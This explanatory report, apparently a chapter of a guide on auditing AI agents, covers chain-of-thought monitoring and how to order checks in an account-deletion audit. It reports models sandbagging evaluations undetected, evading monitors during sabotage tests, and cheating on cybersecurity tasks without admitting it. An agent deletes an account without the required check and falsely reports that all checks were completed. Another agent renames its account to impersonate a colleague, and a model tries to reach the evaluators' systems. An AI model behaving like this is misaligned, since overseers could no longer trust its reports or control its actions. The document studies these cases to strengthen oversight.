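The researchers found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. For $N$ tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_N$, it is

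$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of pretraining, so a developer can hardly avoid this cause of missing steps without making the model less capable.

Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. For example, a design that passes information through the same layers several times could fit more dependent steps between one written word and the next. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability, the other proxy.

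OpenAI concludes that as models become more intelligent, their chains of thought will become harder to monitor, but it acknowledges that both proxies are imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can control its text may never use that ability to hide anything. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some tests, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that the conditions for monitoring are getting worse than it does of how many steps are already missing from agents' reasoning.

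Cost is another pressure to shorten the reasoning. According to the same report, OpenAI found in earlier research that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a company that handles millions of requests has a financial reason to choose the stronger model, which gives auditors less reasoning to check.

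### Why the two findings on reinforcement learning may differ

In a March study, reinforcement learning sharply reduced controllability, but OpenAI reported in November that reinforcement learning can increase it. The results probably differ because the studies involved different kinds of training, although this is an inference from their set-ups and not a finding of either study.

The March result came from a seven-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Its reward depended on whether the answer was right, so training did not encourage it to follow instructions about how to reason. Following them could even lower its reward if a forbidden word was useful for solving the problem. This kind of training also tends to make chains longer, and longer chains score lower on controllability.

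The November study covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia. Developers train such models on a much wider range of tasks, many of which reward following instructions closely. The models in the March tests were already far better at controlling their final output than their reasoning, and broad training may have extended some of that skill to the reasoning. Pressure to save computation may also have helped, because a short chain is easier to control throughout.

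If this is right, knowing only that a model was trained with reinforcement learning is not enough to predict what will happen to its reasoning. A fairer comparison would be to train copies of one model on different rewards and then measure how well each copy controls chains of thought of equal length.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

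According to OpenAI, as quoted in the technology publication The Stack, Astra often writes shorter chains of thought that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and its chains are more often empty or nearly empty. OpenAI was confident that changes to the architecture had not caused this. The decline was instead correlated with the model's ability to do tasks without writing down its reasoning. This doesn't contradict the November study, because an architectural change can improve unwritten reasoning in an experiment without being the reason Astra became harder to monitor.

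Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows Astra's capabilities more than its usual behavior. In its broader evaluations, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. It also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and took this to mean that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

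That limit offers an auditor little reassurance, because an agent can skip a check with hardly any reasoning. Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no chain-of-thought tokens, even at the model's highest reasoning settings. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

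If the account-deletion agent ran on such a model, its record might show a deletion with no reasoning. The auditor should mark the reasoning as missing, because a judge that looks only for suspicious sentences would pass an empty text.

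## Putting the checks together in one audit

The checks need different resources and use different evidence, so an auditor has to decide what to show each checker, which check to run first, and what to do when one fails. Giving a checker more to read can make it less effective. In a British simulation, a monitor missed far more violations when given the agent's full reasoning than when given only its actions.

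### Whether a monitor should see the reasoning

Showing a monitor the agent's reasoning can help because reasoning can contain things no action log records. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than a model that leaves this out. Exame reports that in tests published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, reading the reasoning helped identify problems that a monitor missed when it saw only the actions. According to thezvi, monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra. Taylor, first author of the AI Security Institute's monitorability study, personally thinks that models that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught, for example by reading their reasoning. None of these sources gives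 a rate, so they support the claim that reasoning can help a monitor but don't show how much it helps.

A test by the AI Security Institute (AISI) is evidence against showing monitors the full chain of thought. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra review records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed the violation in 19% of these records when it saw only the action log, and in 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

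OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records in this comparison or explain why the monitor got worse. With 20 records, the monitor would have missed about 4 and then about 10, a difference that might be due to chance. With 200, it would have missed 38 and then 102, which chance could hardly explain. Exame also gives no false-alarm rates. If false alarms fell sharply too, the monitor may only have been flagging less overall, and a lower threshold might recover some of the loss. If they did not, it became worse at telling violations from good work. The simulation involved no real systems, and the figures cover one monitor and one agent. They are a strong reason to test a monitor both ways, but a weak basis for predicting how another monitor would do.

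Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) reports on research that suggests monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Some models wrote hardly any reasoning for the step that a reviewer later flagged. When asked afterwards, the models identified their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

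An auditor can get some of the benefit of the reasoning, with less of the risk, by running the monitor twice. The first pass checks only the actions, and the software stores its verdict. The second pass checks the reasoning as well. A flag from either pass counts, so the reasoning can add a flag but never remove one. In AISI's simulation, this arrangement would have missed at most 19% of the violations, because a violation escapes only if both passes miss it. It also produces more false alarms. If the two passes wrongly flagged 5% and 4% of good records, together they would wrongly flag between 5% and 9%.

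### Evidence that can settle the question

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked what a weaker model needs to see to judge a stronger agent's work. They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues in Python software. Of these, 101 failed the projects' official tests, 76 of them because of an omission.

In one task, the agent had to make Django, a framework for building websites, reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of database query. It added a check, in the right place, that the value was in the list `(True, False)`, and wrote a test for it. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the check lets 1 through. This omission is very hard to spot on a quick read because every line of the code change looks sensible and nobody wrote down the case of 1.

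Reviewers did badly with the usual evidence. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, saw only the patches for nine such omissions and accepted all nine. Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B read the full traces and still caught just 17% of omissions. The researchers then gave reviewers organised but unchecked notes that listed the requirements and possible gaps. Finally, they supplied the official test results. The table gives percentages for 90 faulty and 32 good patches that were not used to design the study.

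| Reviewer | Faulty caught, unchecked notes | Good rejected, unchecked notes | Faulty caught, test results | Good rejected, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 75 | 98 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B | 69 | 66 | 96 | 9 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43 | 44 | 91 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51 | 41 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 28 | 19 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 62 | 100 | 0 |

When the notes were unchecked, the reviewers that caught more faults also rejected more good work. Model size did not predict review quality; the 8-billion-parameter model caught far more faults than the 235-billion-parameter one.

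Guo and colleagues call the results in the last two columns an upper bound, because the same official tests define which patches are good, so a reviewer who sees their results has in effect seen the answer. Surprisingly, some reviewers still got it wrong. Qwen-2.5 72B rejected nearly half of the good patches. In a separate set of correct patches, small models sometimes wrote that the official tests had failed when the evidence they were given showed a pass. The researchers advise letting a program act on a clear result instead of asking a small model to read it again.

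They call a disputed requirement groundable when the reviewer can use an independent check to determine whether it is met. For example, a log entry can settle whether "the register returned 'no hold' for this account before the deletion," but the reviewer has no such check for "the agent took legal risk seriously."

As with the medical notes, reviewers did better when they knew what to look for. On 15 artificial omissions where the code still ran, Llama 3.1 8B caught 7% without help and 100% when given evidence that identified the missing piece. This doesn't show that software can find an omission that nobody has listed.

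### Running decisive checks first

Official tests don't exist for most new work, so Guo and colleagues also built a sequence of checks that does without them:

1. If the agent changed no code, reject.
2. If automatic analysis finds an error that the patch caused, reject.
3. Have a model write a test for the requested behaviour. Keep the test only if it fails on the original code, then run it on the patched code and accept or reject accordingly.
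4. Send whatever remains to Llama 3.1 8B, which votes five times and may abstain.

The sequence rejected 68 of 89 faulty patches, but also 21 of 32 good ones. It was wrong on 33% of the patches it decided, while rejecting every patch would have been wrong on 26%. This version is therefore unsuitable for making decisions, and the researchers describe it as a stress test.

It still helps show where errors come from. The automatic stages settled only 36 of 121 cases. The other 85 went to the small reviewer, which caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. The generated tests were weak too. Of the patches that failed one, 82% were faulty, compared with 74% of all patches. Of those that passed, only 30% were good, compared with 26% overall. The reviewer therefore seems to have learned little from either result.

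An auditor of agent plans can use this study's order of checks, even if not its tools. Programs run first because they take little compute and can settle some questions outright. If a plan fails a requirement, no further checking is needed, but a pass settles only what that check tests. For example, taking a backup satisfies the backup rule but doesn't show whether the agent respected the hold. The judge then receives only the unresolved questions and the results so far, and it must be allowed to answer "uncertain".

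The rule in step 3 has the same purpose as testing a specification on sample logs, because a check that has never flagged a known bad case may be unable to flag anything.

### Why two checks can miss the same violation

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of violations. It is tempting to multiply and conclude that together they miss 4%. But the chance that both miss is

$$P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses}),$$

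and the second factor is 20% only if the checks fail independently. Usually some violations are harder to see than others, whoever is looking. In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 violations are hard:

| Violations | Number | Missed by each check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to see | 200 | 160 (80%) | 128 |
| Easy to see | 800 | 40 (5%) | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 130 |

Each check misses 20% overall, and together they miss 13%, over three times the 4% you get by multiplying their miss rates, even though the checks err independently within each row. If they missed exactly the same cases, the combined miss rate would be 20%. It can also fall below 4% if each check tends to catch what the other misses, as a program that reads the log and a judge that reads an argument might.

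Models from the same family may have similar blind spots, which AISI calls a risk of correlated failures. In the Astra simulation, both models came from OpenAI. Exame reports that OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and that AISI considers its evaluations less effective and less comparable as a result. The 51% miss rate is compatible with shared blind spots, but establishing them would require running another developer's monitor on the same records.

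The same problem arises when one agent writes both the code and the test. An agent that forgot about the number 1 when writing the Django check would probably forget it again when writing the test. Guo and colleagues therefore used a separate test writer, citing a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson on whether separately developed versions of a program fail independently.

A different model doesn't help when the evidence is wrong. If the scaffold attached another customer's "no hold" reply to this account, the temporal rules, the judge and the comparison with the final report would all miss the error, because all three rely on that entry. The auditor needs evidence from another source, such as the register's own access records. Help Net Security describes an example from AISI's cybersecurity tests, in which a model ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's evaluation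 systems. The attempt set off a security alert that didn't depend on anything the model had written.

An auditor can measure how often both checks miss the same deletions by running them on the same plans with planted deletions. If each check misses the deletions in 20 of 100 plans, and 13 of those plans are the same, the joint miss rate is about 13%. Testing the checks on separate samples cannot show how much their misses overlap.

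### The account-deletion audit from start to finish

The company now audits the original run, in which the agent deleted the account without checking for a hold and reported "all checks completed".

The auditor starts by checking the record. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that anyone who treats an agent as a potential adversary should treat its transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, and the systems that record them as critical to security. A program recalculates the hash chain and compares the last hash with the copy stored in another department. They match, so nobody has changed the log since the session ended. The scaffold could still have failed to record a call, so the auditor asks the team that runs the hold register for its access records, which contain no query from the agent about this account. If the hashes had not matched, the auditor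 would have had to reconstruct the session from the services' own records.

The auditor next checks the specification, the first entry in the chain. The version in force requires a reply of "no hold" before any deletion, and no manager entered a waiver.

A program then applies the rules to the log. The hold rule fails at the deletion, and the other rules pass. No approval was needed because the balance was zero. The agent recorded no revision of its plan, so the hold check counts as omitted and the run fails. This verdict stands even if the auditor later finds that the agent had good reasons. The auditor tells the legal department before continuing the audit, because the account may have been under a hold.

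The final report lists all checks as complete, but according to the log, the hold check was not. The auditor should also confirm that the model wrote the report. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 58 failed runs from one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. In the account-deletion record, the report matches the model's last message.

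Having established that the agent skipped the step, the auditor now turns to the reasoning to find out why. A judge is asked whether the plan includes a hold check and answers "absent." Suppose the company runs an open-weight model, so it has the full reasoning text, and neither that text nor the agent's instructions mention holds. The most likely explanation is that nobody told the agent about the rule. If the reasoning had instead contained a decision to skip a slow register, the company would have a different problem, because the agent would have known about the check.

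This run fails without an intervention test, and there is no register reply to change because the agent never queried the register. The test becomes useful once the company has added the hold check to the agent's instructions. The company then runs the agent 40 times in a copy of its system, with a simulated register that returns "no hold" in half the runs and "active hold" in the other half. Suppose the agent queries the register every time and deletes the account in all 20 runs without a hold and in 1 of the 20 with a hold. Its decision clearly depends on the reply, but one wrongful deletion in 20 is far too many for an irreversible action.

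| Check | Finding | Conclusion it permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Hashes match, and the register has no query from the agent | The missing entry is a missing call | A program and one request to another team |
| Specification | Hold check required, no waiver | The step was compulsory | Expert time before the agent starts, little per run |
| Action log | Deletion without a "no hold" reply | The agent broke the rule | A program, with no model calls |
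| Final report | "All checks completed" | The report misleads its reader | A few minutes, or one model call per claim |
| Reasoning | No mention of holds | The agent probably didn't know the rule | Model calls and a person's reading time |
| Intervention test | 20 of 20 deletions without a hold, 1 of 20 with one | The repaired agent uses the reply, but not reliably | 40 full runs in a copy of the system |

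A formal derivation would add little here, because the log rules already cover the same preconditions. Inspecting the model's activations might help explain the agent's behavior, but it would take much more work.

The checks run in the same order when the log is clean, but the later ones matter more. If the agent had queried the register, received "no hold" and deleted the account, the first four checks would all pass. An auditor who suspected that the agent had deleted the account because of the note "must go today" would then need the intervention test.

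### Responding to a failure

The legal department needs to know whether a hold was in force when the agent deleted the account, so it should ask for the register's history, not just its current state. If there was a hold, the company restores the backup to protected storage. If there wasn't, the company has lost nothing, but the run still fails the audit.

The company should also suspend deletions by this agent and run the hold rule on the logs of all its earlier deletions, which takes a program a few minutes. An omission caused by missing instructions has probably happened many times, and some of the other customers may have been in litigation.

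Restoring the agent to an earlier point and letting it try again often doesn't fix the failure. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated. In the deletion case, an agent that restarts with the same instructions will skip the hold check again. Restarting can also do further damage if the agent repeats actions that have already taken effect. Wang and colleagues note that agents restored by current frameworks can issue the same payment twice.

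Restoring the agent also does not undo its effects on other systems. In one reported case, an agent had to get information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would not have changed the account's name back.

The most useful finding for an auditor is that in 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. The study includes only failed runs, so it leaves out tasks that a response saved and can't show how often responses work. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs. In 37 of the 88 runs with a human label for the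 decisive mistake, it placed the origin of the fault earlier than that label. The two labels answer slightly different questions, so this isn't necessarily an error, but the percentages depend on one model's annotations. Even so, they support giving every type of flag a named owner and a required response in advance.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

Taylor and colleagues describe monitors that block an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach to oversight. Reviewing actions afterwards takes fewer resources and doesn't interrupt good work, but it can be too late to prevent harm. Rein links to an OpenAI incident report in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run was stopped 2.5 hours after that. An agent can delete an account in a second, so even this response, which is fast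 by most standards, could come too late.

The choice can be put as a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the share of proposed actions that are violations, $D$ the check's detection rate and $F$ its false-alarm rate. Let $H$ be the extra harm that blocking a violation prevents compared with finding it later, and $c$ the cost of wrongly stopping a good action. Blocking is worthwhile when

$$p\,D\,H > (1-p)\,F\,c.$$

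Suppose 1 action in 50 is a violation, and a judge detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of good actions. The left side is $0.02 \times 0.8 \times H = 0.016H$ and the right side is $0.98 \times 0.02 \times c = 0.0196c$, so blocking is worthwhile if $H$ is more than about 1.2 times $c$. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of good actions, $H$ would need to be more than about 6 times $c$. Destroying evidence in a lawsuit easily meets either condition when a wrongful block causes only a few minutes' delay. For a clumsy confirmation message, $H$ is close to zero because the company can send a correction, so reviewing afterwards is enough.

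Under the formula, programs that apply exact rules are the better choice for blocking, because their false-alarm rates can be very low. For the account deletion, a program outside the agent's control should block the call unless the log already contains proof that every precondition is met. This block would have stopped the 1 deletion in 20 from the intervention test.

A judge's flag on the reasoning is weaker evidence, and stopping every flagged action would soon exhaust people's patience. In AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a detection can trigger either automated safeguards or human review. A flag on a reversible step can go into a queue for later review, while a flag on the deletion can pause the call until a person has looked at it, since waiting an hour does the customer little harm.

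The company can check the final report only after the agent finishes the work, but it can hold the report back from the customer until a program has compared it with the log. A later review should also cover the soundness of the agent's reasoning and any drift in how often it revises its plans, and should include some runs that no check flagged.

Every blocked call should leave its own entry in the log. An agent that regularly tries to delete accounts without a hold reply needs new instructions, even if the block stops it every time.
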